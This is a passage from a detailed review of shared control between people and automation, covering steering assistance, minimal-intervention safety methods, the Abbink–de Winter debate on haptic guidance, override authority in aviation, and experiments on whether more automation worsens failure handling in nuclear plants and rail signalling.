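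One way to avoid the problem is to follow only one of the two commands. Cimolino and Graham (2022) surveyed 55 shared-control systems in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* and separated those that combine the commands from those that select one. If the user of a smart wheelchair steers into traffic by mistake, for instance, the software can discard that command and turn the chair along the pavement. She then loses control completely for a moment, and the software has to identify correctly what she meant to do.

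### The smallest safe change

Minimal-intervention methods look for the safe command that is closest to the person's own:

$$\min_u \,(u - u_{\text{human}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{\text{next}} \in S$$

Here $x_{\text{next}}$ is the machine's state (its position and speed) one step later, and $S$ is the set of safe states. In the crate example, a driver who steers 10 degrees to the left is safe, so the system changes nothing. If she steers only 4 degrees to the left, the system increases the angle to 6 degrees. Averaging her 4 degrees to the left with the automation's 10 degrees to the right would have given 3 degrees to the right and caused a crash.

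$S$ must exclude both collisions and states from which a collision can no longer be avoided. A car travelling at 130 km/h, 60 metres from an obstacle, needs about 82 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle unless it can swerve. In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) therefore admit a state to $S$ only if some available command will keep the machine inside $S$ at the next step, for any disturbance within a fixed limit. The next state then meets the same condition, so the machine can stay inside $S$ indefinitely. They compute these sets in advance, which leaves about 2 milliseconds of calculation for each step.

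The "non-convex" in their title refers to the crate problem. A set is convex if it contains everything between any two of its members. The set of safe steering angles is not convex, because it includes 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right but not zero. Chaubey and colleagues handle this by giving each obstacle a set of on-off switches, one per side. The software can ignore most of the sides, but it must keep the machine beyond at least one of them. It can change which one, so the person can still decide which way round to go.

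They tested the method on 66 people, who used a joystick to steer a simulated robot through a maze, once with assistance and once without. With the assistance on, nobody collided. People also finished faster, even though the comparison counted only the collision-free stretches of the unassisted runs, and they reported less effort and more control. The lack of collisions mostly confirms the mathematics, since the obstacles stood still and the software had an exact model of how the robot would move, neither of which is true on a street. In a small physical test, a robot arm carried a 19-millimetre peg through 32-millimetre passages in five trials without touching the sides.

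One participant reported driving slowly and being ready to take detours without assistance, but choosing shorter, more aggressive routes with it. Participants who began with the assistance were slower when they later had to drive without it, which the researchers read as a possible sign of reliance. A shorter route past the obstacles is an advantage in a maze, but on a road it is an advantage only as long as the assistance works.

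Minimal intervention can also be abrupt. If the driver approaches the crate while steering 1 degree to the left, the nearest safe command is 6 degrees to the left. If her hand trembles and she steers 1 degree to the right, the nearest safe command is 6 degrees to the right. A 2-degree change in her steering therefore changes the car's steering by 12 degrees, at a moment when a surprise is most dangerous.

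### Assistance that adapts to the person

The weights used in arbitration can vary. The systems that Marcano and colleagues reviewed adjust the automation's authority to the driver's state and effort, or to the time left before a collision or lane departure. The researchers found that including a model of the driver helps reduce conflicts at the wheel. The methods in two recent papers go further and estimate how the person is behaving during the task.

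Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, deal with a driver who wants to merge between two cars. They leave the steering aside and concentrate on her speed, because a clumsy merge makes the car behind brake and sends a wave of braking down the lane. The automation adds its acceleration to hers:

$$u = u_{\text{human}} + u_{\text{automation}}$$

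The driver switches at random between two modes, one for when she finds the task easy and one for when she finds it hard. The car cannot measure the mode directly, so the controller works from an estimate and has to keep the traffic stable even when the estimate is wrong. In simulations based on recorded traffic, the controller reduced the disturbances and shortened the lane change. A minimal-intervention version used less automated effort and was more comfortable, but it was moderately less stable and efficient.

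In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) account for the fact that people do not reason perfectly about what a robot will do. Before the task begins, they build a few models of human behavior. In the simplest, the person acts as if the robot were not there. They then compute the robot's best response to that person, a second model in which the person responds best to that robot, and so on. During the task, the software compares the machine's actual motion with the motion that the person in each model would have caused, gives recent evidence more weight, and assigns each model a probability.

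The robot then acts on all the probabilities. Suppose it assigns a 70 per cent probability to the person pushing with a force of 2 units and 30 per cent to her not pushing at all, and the task needs 3 units in total. The expected push is 1.4, so a robot designed only to reach the total would add 1.6. A robot that planned only for the most likely behaviour would add 1, which would be too little if she didn't push. In simulation, using the full distribution gave the robot a lower accumulated cost than either planning for the most likely behaviour or averaging its prepared responses.

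Neither study had human participants. The estimate also fails when a driver does something outside the prepared collection of behaviours, as a startled or drunk driver may. An expected command has the same weakness as a blended one. If the driver is equally likely to pass the crate on the left or the right, her expected command is straight ahead, and a robot that relies on it plans for something she will not do.

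### Abbink against de Winter

None of these methods settles whether drivers should share control at all. David Abbink, the engineer who led the work on the strict definition of shared control, debated that question with his colleague Joost de Winter in front of students for about ten years.

Abbink argues that a driver who is responsible for what the car does should share control with it. He attributes common problems with automation, such as inattention, lost skill and misplaced trust, to trading control rather than to the automation itself, since the same software can be used to share or trade control. A driver who shares control always has something to do. She can feel immediately when the automation weakens or pulls the wrong way, and correct it without switching it off, using the fast reflexes that keep people upright on a bicycle. The automation can also learn which path she prefers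 from her corrections.

His best evidence comes from a simulator study that Flemisch's group published in 2008, in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. The drivers who had been sharing control stayed in the lane, while all of those who had handed control to the automation drove off the road. In another study, by Mulder and colleagues, drivers with haptic guidance strayed less from the lane than drivers without it, and less than the guidance did with nobody holding the wheel.

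For Abbink, the purpose of sharing control is to have a driver ready when the automation fails. Sharing control also improves ordinary driving slightly, which gives drivers a reason to accept it. The driver can't read or watch a film, but one who is liable for a crash shouldn't be doing so anyway. Airline pilots manage with traded control because they have training, procedures and time that drivers lack. Abbink agrees that control should be traded once a manufacturer takes responsibility while the automation is active.

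De Winter thinks that keeping a person in the control loop mostly preserves that person's errors. In a study by Melman and colleagues, drivers on a narrow road were on average 0.087 metres from the centre of the lane when steering by hand and 0.074 metres with haptic guidance, a difference of 1.3 centimetres. Another study, on a wider road, found a larger gain, from 0.23 metres to between 0.14 and 0.16. But full automation keeps a car in the centre of its lane better than people do, so if accuracy is the aim, there is no reason for a person to share the steering.

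Melman's drivers also used some of the benefit of guidance to drive faster. They averaged 113.3 km/h with guidance and 105.7 km/h without it, a 7 per cent increase that means 15 per cent more energy in a crash. The effect disappeared when the guidance faded above a set speed, so designers can prevent this problem. De Winter replies that a speed limiter would be enough if speeding is the concern.

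Conflicts are harder to prevent through design. If the driver tries to change lanes while the automation is keeping the car in its lane, they steer against each other, and software that predicts the driver's intentions will sometimes be wrong. In a survey of commercial cars, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistants less than adaptive cruise control, partly because of the discomfort. If they switch the assistant off, it no longer protects anyone. A driver who follows the planned path closely may also feel no force, and so cannot tell whether the guidance is on.

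De Winter considers the failure before the bend a rare worst case. Authorities investigate such accidents and engineers remove the causes, as they do in aviation. He would rather count everyone automation might save, given that road crashes kill some 1.35 million people a year.

To show what this could mean, he used a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which a pedestrian appeared and the car had to swerve. In some trials the automation steered correctly, and in others it steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter assumed that real automation would be right in 99 per cent of emergencies and would do the worst possible thing in the other 1 per cent, and estimated the collisions:

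| Who steers in the emergency | Collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver with strong haptic guidance | 55 |
| Driver with weak haptic guidance | 228 |

The 10 collisions happen in the 10 emergencies in which the automation is wrong. With guidance, most collisions happen because the driver freezes or resists the automation when it is right.

De Winter adds that automation would still cause fewer crashes than strong guidance if it were right only 75 per cent of the time, rather than 99 per cent. It would then have 250 collisions per 1,000. For strong guidance to do worse than that, yet have only 55 collisions per 1,000 at 99 per cent, drivers using it must have crashed in at least 86 per cent of the trials in which the automation steered the wrong way. Strong guidance therefore left them almost no chance to correct a bad swerve. This made it close to traded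 control, so weak guidance is the better test of what a driver can contribute.

The table also leaves out swerves when there is no emergency. Automation alone had 45 fewer collisions than strong guidance per 1,000 emergencies. That advantage would disappear if needless swerves caused 45 extra crashes over the same number of emergencies and guided drivers resisted all of those swerves. The experiment could not measure how often such crashes would happen. It also did not test automation with drivers holding a wheel that turns with the car, because the automated condition disconnected the steering wheel. In a related experiment with a connected wheel, participants were often unwilling to let go.

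Abbink would exclude the comparison because emergency steering is envelope protection, and drivers don't rely on it to get through a normal bend. De Winter says this removes the counterexample from the debate. Abbink seems right about the classification. The figures are good evidence for letting a car take over at the last second, but they provide little evidence about who should steer before then. De Winter also cited Mercedes's Level 3 system as a sign that traded control was arriving, but several carmakers have since begun to retreat from Level 3.

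A third colleague, Petermeijer, accuses both Abbink and de Winter of picking convenient results. He notes that there is little evidence for Abbink's claim that keeping hands on the wheel keeps drivers attentive. Some Tesla drivers have taped drink cans to the steering wheel so that the car would detect a hand. He also objects that de Winter proves little by blaming human error for nearly all crashes, because the law makes drivers responsible for almost everything a car does. In one of the few direct comparisons, Petermeijer and his colleagues tested traded control and haptic guidance on a test track, using the same control software for both and having it steer uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Those with haptic guidance steered further away against a counter-torque, and drivers preferred this version.

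Petermeijer's own answer depends on how complex the surroundings are. On a quiet motorway, the automation seldom fails and can give long notice, so trading control works. In more varied traffic, the automation fails unpredictably, but a driver who shares control is already holding the wheel and can correct it at once. In a crowded city centre, even shared control may have to give way to manual driving. He draws this as three curves of performance against complexity, which he calls hypothetical. No experiment has measured where they cross, and the crossing points will move as automation improves.

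### Where both hold the same control

Haptic guidance works because the person and the machine both act continuously on one control, and the person can feel the machine's force. This is also possible with an aircraft's stick, a surgical instrument or the handle of a remote manipulator. Flemisch and colleagues describe a drone controller that surrounds obstacles with an artificial force field. As the operator steers towards a wall, the stick pushes back, and the push grows as the drone gets closer. This reduces the load on her eyes, which she has to rely on almost entirely because she isn't on board.

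Surgeons use "virtual fixtures", which are boundaries or paths that exist only in software. The RIO arm enforces one such boundary, and a robot can also guide a needle along a planned path during suturing. Virtual fixtures suit surgery because the surgeon can often mark the safe region before the operation, which a driver cannot do for a street.

*Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, reviewed 195 papers on shared control published in three leading robotics outlets between 2020 and 2024. Assistive robots accounted for 49, medical robots for 35, drones for 11 and industrial robots for only 9. A fifth of the papers reported fewer than two participants, which usually means no formal user study, and the studies with more than two had a median of 10. Studies of that size are enough to show that a surgeon or a pilot can work with a guiding force, but far too small to estimate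 how often it prevents an accident. The 1.3-centimetre gain from a driving simulator can't provide that estimate either, because the size of the gain depends on the width of the road, the strength of the torque and the skill of the driver.

Remote control also adds a delay. If the picture from a drone arrives half a second late and the operator's computer uses it to calculate the force on the stick, the stick may push the operator away from a wall that the drone has already passed. Chaubey and colleagues suggest running the safety software on the remote machine, where the delay does not affect it. The machine can then block a dangerous command that arrives late, although the operator will still find out late.

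Some military decisions cannot be shared in this way. A missile crew either fires or doesn't, with no option in between. Crew and computer can share the tracking of an aircraft, but one of them has to decide whether to launch, as in Patriot's two modes.

### What is left to share in a plant

A control-room operator rarely holds anything equivalent to a steering wheel. She enters a setpoint, such as a temperature of 180 °C, and automatic controllers move the valves. Cimolino and Graham's six domains do not include process control.

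Flemisch and colleagues divide a task into three levels: operational (moving the wheel or the valve), tactical (choosing the manoeuvre) and strategic (choosing the destination). Two people carrying a table share all three, since they both bear the weight, steer round the chairs and agree where to put it. In a plant, the automation usually handles the operational level alone. The operator and any advisory software can still cooperate on the other two levels, deciding which setpoint to choose, which procedure to start and whether to keep producing.

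Blending is a poor way to do this. If the operator wants 180 °C and an optimiser recommends 200 °C, then 190 °C may be a sensible compromise, or it may spoil the product. Blending works even less well for procedures. If a vessel is leaking, the operator might want to close its outlet to isolate it, while the software recommends opening the outlet to drain it. A half-open outlet would neither isolate the vessel nor drain it quickly. This is the crate problem again, but in a plant the software often has time to show its reason and wait for a reply, which a lane-keeping assistant does not.

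Minimal intervention carries over better than blending does. If the safe limit is 205 °C and the operator types 215, the system can set the target to 205 instead and tell her why. The limit must account for where the process is heading, as Chaubey's safe set does, because a reactor still below its limit may already be heating too fast to cool. But this method needs an accurate model of the process, and a leak or blocked pipe may make the model inaccurate when the operator most needs a reliable limit.

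Some industrial workers also steer a machine by hand. Hagenow and colleagues mention a polishing task in which the robot does the routine stretches and the worker guides it through the difficult ones. Machines for handling hazardous material work much like surgical robots. The steering-wheel results are therefore more relevant to the factory floor than to the control room.

### Stepping in at the last moment

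Emergency braking systems brake late because the driver may still be about to steer around the obstacle. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² must start braking at least 0.87 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle. At 130 km/h, it needs 2.3 seconds. Swerving takes about the same time at any speed. A car accelerating sideways at 5 m/s² moves two metres to the side in 0.9 seconds. So at motorway speed, for more than a second, braking alone can no longer prevent the crash but the driver can still steer clear. A system that brakes while steering clear is still possible will sometimes overrule a driver who was about to change lanes.

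Abbink gives 0.8 seconds before impact as an example threshold for emergency braking. If the brakes worked fully at once, a car doing 50 km/h would hit the obstacle at about 14 km/h, and a car doing 130 km/h would hit it at about 104 km/h. A threshold this late avoids most conflicts with the driver, but at high speed the braking mainly makes a crash less severe.

US F-16 fighters carry an automatic system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The reasoning about when to step in is much the same as for a car. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up whenever the ground was near would make their work impossible and lead them to switch it off. The system should act when even a good pilot would have almost no room left to recover, because a pilot who hasn't begun to pull up by then has probably misjudged the height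 or lost consciousness.

Petermeijer's account of emergency braking fits both systems. However complicated the surroundings are, the decision is simple at the last moment, because a crash is nearly certain and doing nothing guarantees it. The problem is easier for aircraft in one respect, because the ground does not move, engineers can store its shape in advance, and there is usually free air above. A car has to distinguish a child from a plastic bag, and it may hit somebody else if it swerves.

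In other respects the aircraft is at a disadvantage. It is still flying after it pulls up, so somebody has to take the controls again. In combat, climbing may also expose it to the radar that the pilot was flying low to avoid. The rule of acting late, and only when the person can no longer cope, still applies, but the threshold has to be set for each machine because it depends on how fast the machine can escape and how much harm a needless escape would do.

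### Automation that the operator cannot override

Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driving aviation forward; Contrasting driving automation and aviation automation*, call automation "soft" if the person can override it and "hard" if it can override the person. Boeing has a reputation for soft automation and Airbus for hard, although both use similar sensors and control devices. In cars, lane-keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control are soft, while Banks and colleagues count emergency braking, anti-lock brakes and traction control as hard. One product can combine both types. For example, Tesla's Autopilot lets the driver request a lane change but can block it as unsafe.

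They find no evidence that either approach is better. Most accidents that involve a mismatch between pilot and automation happen on Airbus aircraft, while accidents without such a mismatch are more common on Boeing aircraft. This is roughly what we would expect if hard automation prevents some pilot errors but causes some conflicts between pilot and automation. But these counts cannot show which approach leads to fewer deaths unless they are adjusted for how much each type flies, where, and with which crews.

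A 2009 crash near Buffalo shows what can go wrong with soft automation. The captain of Continental Flight 3407 reacted to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls when he should have pushed them forward. He pulled repeatedly, overrode two safety systems, and everyone on board died. Banks and colleagues list the aircraft as a Boeing, but it was a Bombardier turboprop, so the crash illustrates the danger of overriding safety systems without being evidence about Boeing. Hard automation cannot protect a crew once it has lost the measurements it depends on. In the same year, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

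Whether to allow an override depends on who is usually right when the person and the automation disagree, which is not the same as how reliable the automation is overall. In de Winter's 1,000 emergencies, the automation is right in 990. A distracted driver might resist it in all 10 cases where it is wrong and in 90 where it is right. They then disagree 100 times, and the automation is right in 90 of them. A skilled and attentive pilot might also resist it in all 10 cases where it is wrong, but in only 5 where it is right. They then disagree 15 times, and the pilot is right in 10 of them. If the two kinds of mistake are about equally harmful, the automation should have the final say over the driver but not over the pilot.

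These numbers are invented, and nobody can work out the real ones from a system's average reliability. The real numbers also change in war, when an enemy who can trigger the automation's mistakes may turn the 10 wrong cases into hundreds, and a crew without an override cannot intervene.

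## Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

Researchers use the term "lumberjack effect" for the claim that a higher degree of automation improves performance in routine work but makes it worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. For example, a driver who lets the car steer as well as control its speed has an easier trip than one who lets it control only speed, but she may know less about the traffic around her when the automation fails.

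The proposed cause is a loss of situation awareness, or knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A driver who is steering has to look at the road, but once the car steers, she can attend to something else. Bainbridge had made much the same argument about plant operators. According to the lumberjack effect, the problem grows with each further step of automation.

There is little evidence from professional operators on whether more automation makes failures harder to handle, and researchers have argued for years about what that evidence shows. If the effect holds in every field, designers could use driving experiments as a guide to how far to automate a control room.

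### Eighteen experiments

To compare degrees of automation, researchers usually divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. If a pump fails in a plant, for example, the automation could pick out the relevant readings, diagnose the failure, recommend closing a valve, or close the valve itself. The degree of automation is higher if the automation covers a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

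This ranks systems by how automated they are, but gives no unit for measuring the difference. A system that diagnoses faults and recommends actions is more automated than one that only diagnoses, but nobody can say by how much. Some systems cannot be ranked against each other, such as one that only diagnoses, but very thoroughly, and one that diagnoses crudely but also acts.

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the versions by degree of automation and again by the results, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which without ties is

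$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs of versions, $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. Three versions make three pairs. If performance improves with every step of automation, all three pairs are in the same order and $\tau$ is 1. If one pair is in the opposite order, $\tau$ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If performance gets worse with every step, $\tau$ is −1.

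| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Better with more automation | No clear difference | Worse with more automation | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |

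The minus sign for workload means people reported less work, which is an improvement. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the other three passed it.

The benefit of more automation in routine work is well supported. The evidence that it worsens performance after a breakdown comes from nine experiments, five of which found the effect. These averages show only how consistently performance changed with automation, not by how much. Suppose high automation lengthens operators' recovery time from 20 seconds to 22 in one experiment and from 20 to 200 in another. If both differences are statistically significant, both experiments score −1, so a designer cannot use the −0.34 to predict how many seconds an operator will lose. The researchers also treated every difference that was not significant as a tie, so a small experiment could score zero even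 if the effect was real.

Onnasch and colleagues thought the step that mattered most was from automation that analyses information to automation that chooses an action. An operator who is told that a pump has failed still has to decide what to do, which keeps her thinking about the process, whereas one who is told to close a valve can just close it. In the six experiments that included this step, they reported an average of −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever manual recovery is a serious concern.

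The advice is plausible, but there is little evidence to support it as a general design rule. Judging by the scores for the individual experiments, only two of those six measured recovery after a breakdown, and both came from one group that included Manzey and Onnasch.

### Who took part

Only three of the 18 experiments used professionals. The participants were students in 14 experiments and Air Force personnel new to the task in one. The researchers reported that expertise made no difference to the trade-off, but the three experiments with professionals could hardly have revealed one. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) listed the results for each in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. One, with airline pilots, measured only routine performance. Another, with military personnel controlling drones, measured routine performance and situation awareness and found no effect on either. Only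 the third, with air traffic controllers, tested what happened when the automation failed, and its result was zero on every measure.

The experiment that scored zero gave 20 controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they did better with it than without it. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than by hand, but a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in seven. The meta-analysis counts this as no effect, though it points weakly towards the lumberjack effect.

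In 2020, several researchers who had worked on the meta-analysis called its lack of real operators in complex settings an obvious drawback, and explained that little data on such operators had existed when they did the analysis.

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) have since given the opposite account of who took part in the studies. They write in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that researchers established the classical effects of automation "exclusively in trained operators working within bounded domains". This is true only if "trained" includes students who practised a laboratory task before the experiment. The commentary's main point still holds, because even those students had some preparation for one task, whereas people who ask a chatbot whatever they like may have none.

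### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that results from students doing simple tasks would predict how professionals run a nuclear plant. They argued, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so data from the first cannot reliably predict what happens in the second. This argument may be too broad. If complex systems are that unpredictable, a result from a nuclear simulator is also weak evidence about aircraft or missile batteries.

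The orderly degrees of automation in laboratory experiments may be hard to find in a working plant, where scenarios that differ in automation usually differ in their tasks too. For a 1998 experiment in a realistic nuclear simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, three experts developed six scenarios and classified each as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classification by counting what the automatic devices and the operators had actually done, but the result depended on the formula they used, and they could justify almost any ranking.

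In another experiment, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while the operators helped out when something failed. The researchers identified 17 of 144 cases in which a crew had probably lost track of the process, but after a closer look concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The experiment had no version with less automation, so it could not show whether crews would have done better with more to do.

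*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) provides the main test of the lumberjack effect, using an experiment that researchers ran in 2002 for another purpose. Eight licensed three-person crews worked with a computerised procedure system, which helps operators work through the steps of a procedure. Each crew used a manual version and three increasingly automated ones, with a different variant of the scenario each time.

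The scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system. For about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that every relief valve closed again. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to shut the block valve, a second valve in the same line.

Then a larger disturbance, such as a steam leak or the loss of a cooling pump, activated the pressure relief system, including the faulty valve. The crew had to close the block valve quickly to keep the plant from cooling too fast and losing too much coolant. Later the reactor shut down automatically, the relief system operated once more, and the crew had to deal with the valve again.

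More automation had no detectable effect on how fast the crews responded to the failure, how well they handled it or how much workload they reported. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the degree of automation accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in the awareness scores. But the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with the more automated versions, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect.

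In a companion experiment in a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, as predicted, but had no effect on performance after a failure, on workload or on awareness. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, so the experiment's results on failures are weaker evidence than those from Norway.

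### Was it a fair test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), that the Norwegian experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. Mica Endsley, whose three-part definition of situation awareness most of the field uses, added criticisms in 2024, and Skraaning and Jamieson answered both.

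The most basic disagreement is about what failed. Wickens and colleagues argue that only the valve failed, and that in a proper test the procedure system would have broken down or recommended a wrong step. They suggest that a highly automated aid that still works could even help a crew deal with a broken valve. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the automation was affected too, because the next step in the procedure required the relief system to be in a certain state, and the software could not continue with the valve stuck open. Endsley agreed with most of the other objections but sided with Skraaning and Jamieson here, because many real automation failures look like this.

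For the crew, automation that can no longer do its job has failed, whatever the reason. But when a system halts in the middle of a procedure, the crew can also see that something is wrong and roughly where, a clue they would not get if it carried on with the wrong step. The experiment is evidence about automation that stops visibly, and the lumberjack effect might still appear when automation goes wrong without stopping.

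Crews also had a chance to notice the stuck valve during the routine test, before the emergency that made it dangerous, and then met a similar fault in each of the other three scenarios. Endsley thinks it very unlikely that they were still surprised after the first fault. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that they randomised the order of the versions and that the solution was far from obvious. Some crews never found it, and others found it at different points.

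Randomising the order keeps the crews' learning from favouring one version of the system, but it doesn't make the later failures surprising again. By the last scenario, a crew using the most automated version had already seen several stuck valves. Such a crew is a poor model of an operator who meets her first failure after months of smooth running, when the lumberjack effect should be strongest. Most of the takeover experiments with drivers have the same weakness.

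Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a difference. Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledged that their tests of response time and performance may have been somewhat weak. They then added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which gave them a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. The results were still not close to significant. This is a good answer to the objection, though they could have missed smaller effects. Endsley repeated the complaint about sample size in 2024 without addressing the larger analysis.

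The awareness result is more doubtful than the performance result. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process readings had been, and the researchers counted how often the operators agreed with an expert panel. Wickens and colleagues object that this partly tests general knowledge of the plant. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The more common method is to freeze the simulation without warning and ask people about its current state.

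General knowledge cannot easily explain the result, however, because each crew used all four versions and knew roughly as much about nuclear plants each time. Endsley objects more convincingly that operators who answer at the end of a scenario may have worked out by then what had been going on, so their answers don't show what they knew when the valve stuck. Skraaning and Jamieson say that the valve kept causing trouble throughout, so the operators had to keep it in mind, and that nobody has a fully validated measure of awareness for process control. They also point out that the 2014 meta-analysis accepted indirect signs of lost awareness, such as following wrong advice. Their critics' evidence therefore has a similar problem, but this doesn't make the rating a good measure of awareness during an emergency.

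The operators' complaints about the more automated versions fit the lumberjack effect better than the experiment's other results do. Wickens and colleagues ask why the researchers collected these ratings if they meant to discount them. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the operators may have disliked the new software simply because it was unfamiliar, and that the effect does not cover how people feel. Since the same operators responded as quickly and as well with every version, the ratings are weak evidence of worse performance. They may still matter to a plant, because operators who feel they are losing track of a process may switch the automation off.

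The last objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and handling failures. This is correct, but the claim that more automation makes failures harder to handle can be tested separately. The 2014 meta-analysis also calculated the results for routine performance and failures separately.

Endsley takes the lumberjack effect to mean that more automation makes trouble more likely, which a few experiments without trouble do not refute. She adds that operators are more likely to lose track of a process when automation is steering or adjusting something continuously than when they are working through a checklist, especially if other tasks compete for their attention. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that their crews did have competing tasks, because they had to diagnose several growing problems at once. They also insist that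 the lumberjack effect, as its supporters state it, predicts a decline with no exceptions for checklists, and that its supporters should revise it if it applies only to some tasks.

Endsley's other evidence is a published list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation. She classifies 58 per cent of them as cases in which the crew was out of the loop or lacked situation awareness. These cases show that professionals in complex settings lose track of what automation is doing, as people do in the laboratory. But a list of accidents cannot show that more automation makes failures harder to handle. That would also require counting the failures that crews handled well and comparing aircraft with more and less automation.

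In the Norwegian experiment, trained crews did not get noticeably worse at handling a recurring plant fault when a procedure system took over more of their work. This finding is more relevant to a plant considering such a system than anything measured on students or drivers. It provides little evidence about how crews would handle an unexpected fault or software that gives wrong instructions.

### Rail signallers and drone operators

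Rail signallers also supervise a process that can get worse while they work on it. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience, on a training simulator of the area they controlled every day. In one session, the signallers set every route by hand. In another, the system sent trains along fixed routes unless the signaller changed them. In the third, the software used the timetable to choose routes and decide which train should go first. Halfway through each half-hour session, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station.

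The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well they kept to the timetable.

| | By hand | Fixed routes | Routes from the timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Score for the whole session | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |

Both forms of automation clearly improved on manual signalling, but their scores did not differ significantly. With the most automated version, workload was lowest throughout but rose most when the platform closed. Until then, the signallers had spent much of their time leaning back and watching the screens, and now they had to take an active part again. Balfe and colleagues thought the steep rise might reflect the mental effort of catching up with the situation.

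This rise fits the first part of the lumberjack explanation, in which people follow the process less closely when they have less to do. It doesn't show that they then performed worse, because the simulator gave a single score for each session, which combined performance before and after the closure. The researchers also didn't measure situation awareness, because there was no validated method for measuring it in signalling.

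The signallers also knew that the platform had closed, because the researchers told them. They knew the software could not reliably route trains around it, so they placed electronic reminders on signals to stop it from using certain tracks. The reminders are meant as a safety device, but signallers often use them to steer the automation. An operator who knows where the automation is weak can restrict it before it makes a mistake, just as a driver can switch off cruise control before a roundabout. People cannot do this in an experiment where the automation fails at random moments.

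There is even less evidence from drone routing. In a 2009 experiment by Calhoun, Draper and Ruff, Air Force personnel in a simulator planned routes for drones with different amounts of help. It was the only one of the 18 experiments in which routine performance was worse with more automation, and it found no effect on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning cited it against the lumberjack effect. Endsley cites it in favour, because people tended to be slower with more automation when the automation was unreliable, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The experiment had only six participants, none of them experts in the task, so its results don't settle whether the effect exists.

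### Different ways to fail

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a failure of automation. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson published a classification of the ways automation can go wrong, drawn mainly from aircraft accidents. They wanted to rule out definitions that were too narrow, such as counting only breakdowns of the support system itself, or too broad, such as counting every operator misunderstanding. The table's examples from driving and plants are illustrations.

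| Type of failure | What happens | In a car | In a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation loses a function because of faulty hardware, faulty programming or a loss of power | The lane-keeping computer shuts down | A controller loses power |
| Systemic failure | The automation does what its designers intended, but with false inputs or in conditions they had not planned for | A dirty sensor reports a clear road, and the car keeps its speed | A faulty gauge reads low, and the controller keeps filling the tank |
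| Interaction breakdown | The automation is in a mode that the person does not expect or cannot see, or gives misleading support | The driver believes that the car is still steering | The operator believes that a controller is in automatic mode |

Skraaning and Jamieson list slips and misconceptions separately, such as switching the automation off by accident or misunderstanding it after poor training.

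A systemic failure can be especially hard to notice because every part of the automation may appear to work. Cooke gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*. A failed sensor sent false readings to new flight-control software, which pushed the aircraft's nose down, and Boeing had not drawn enough attention to the software or how it would behave. No single fault explains what happened, since the crew might have recognised the problem if they had known about the software, and the problem might never have occurred if the software had compared more sensors.

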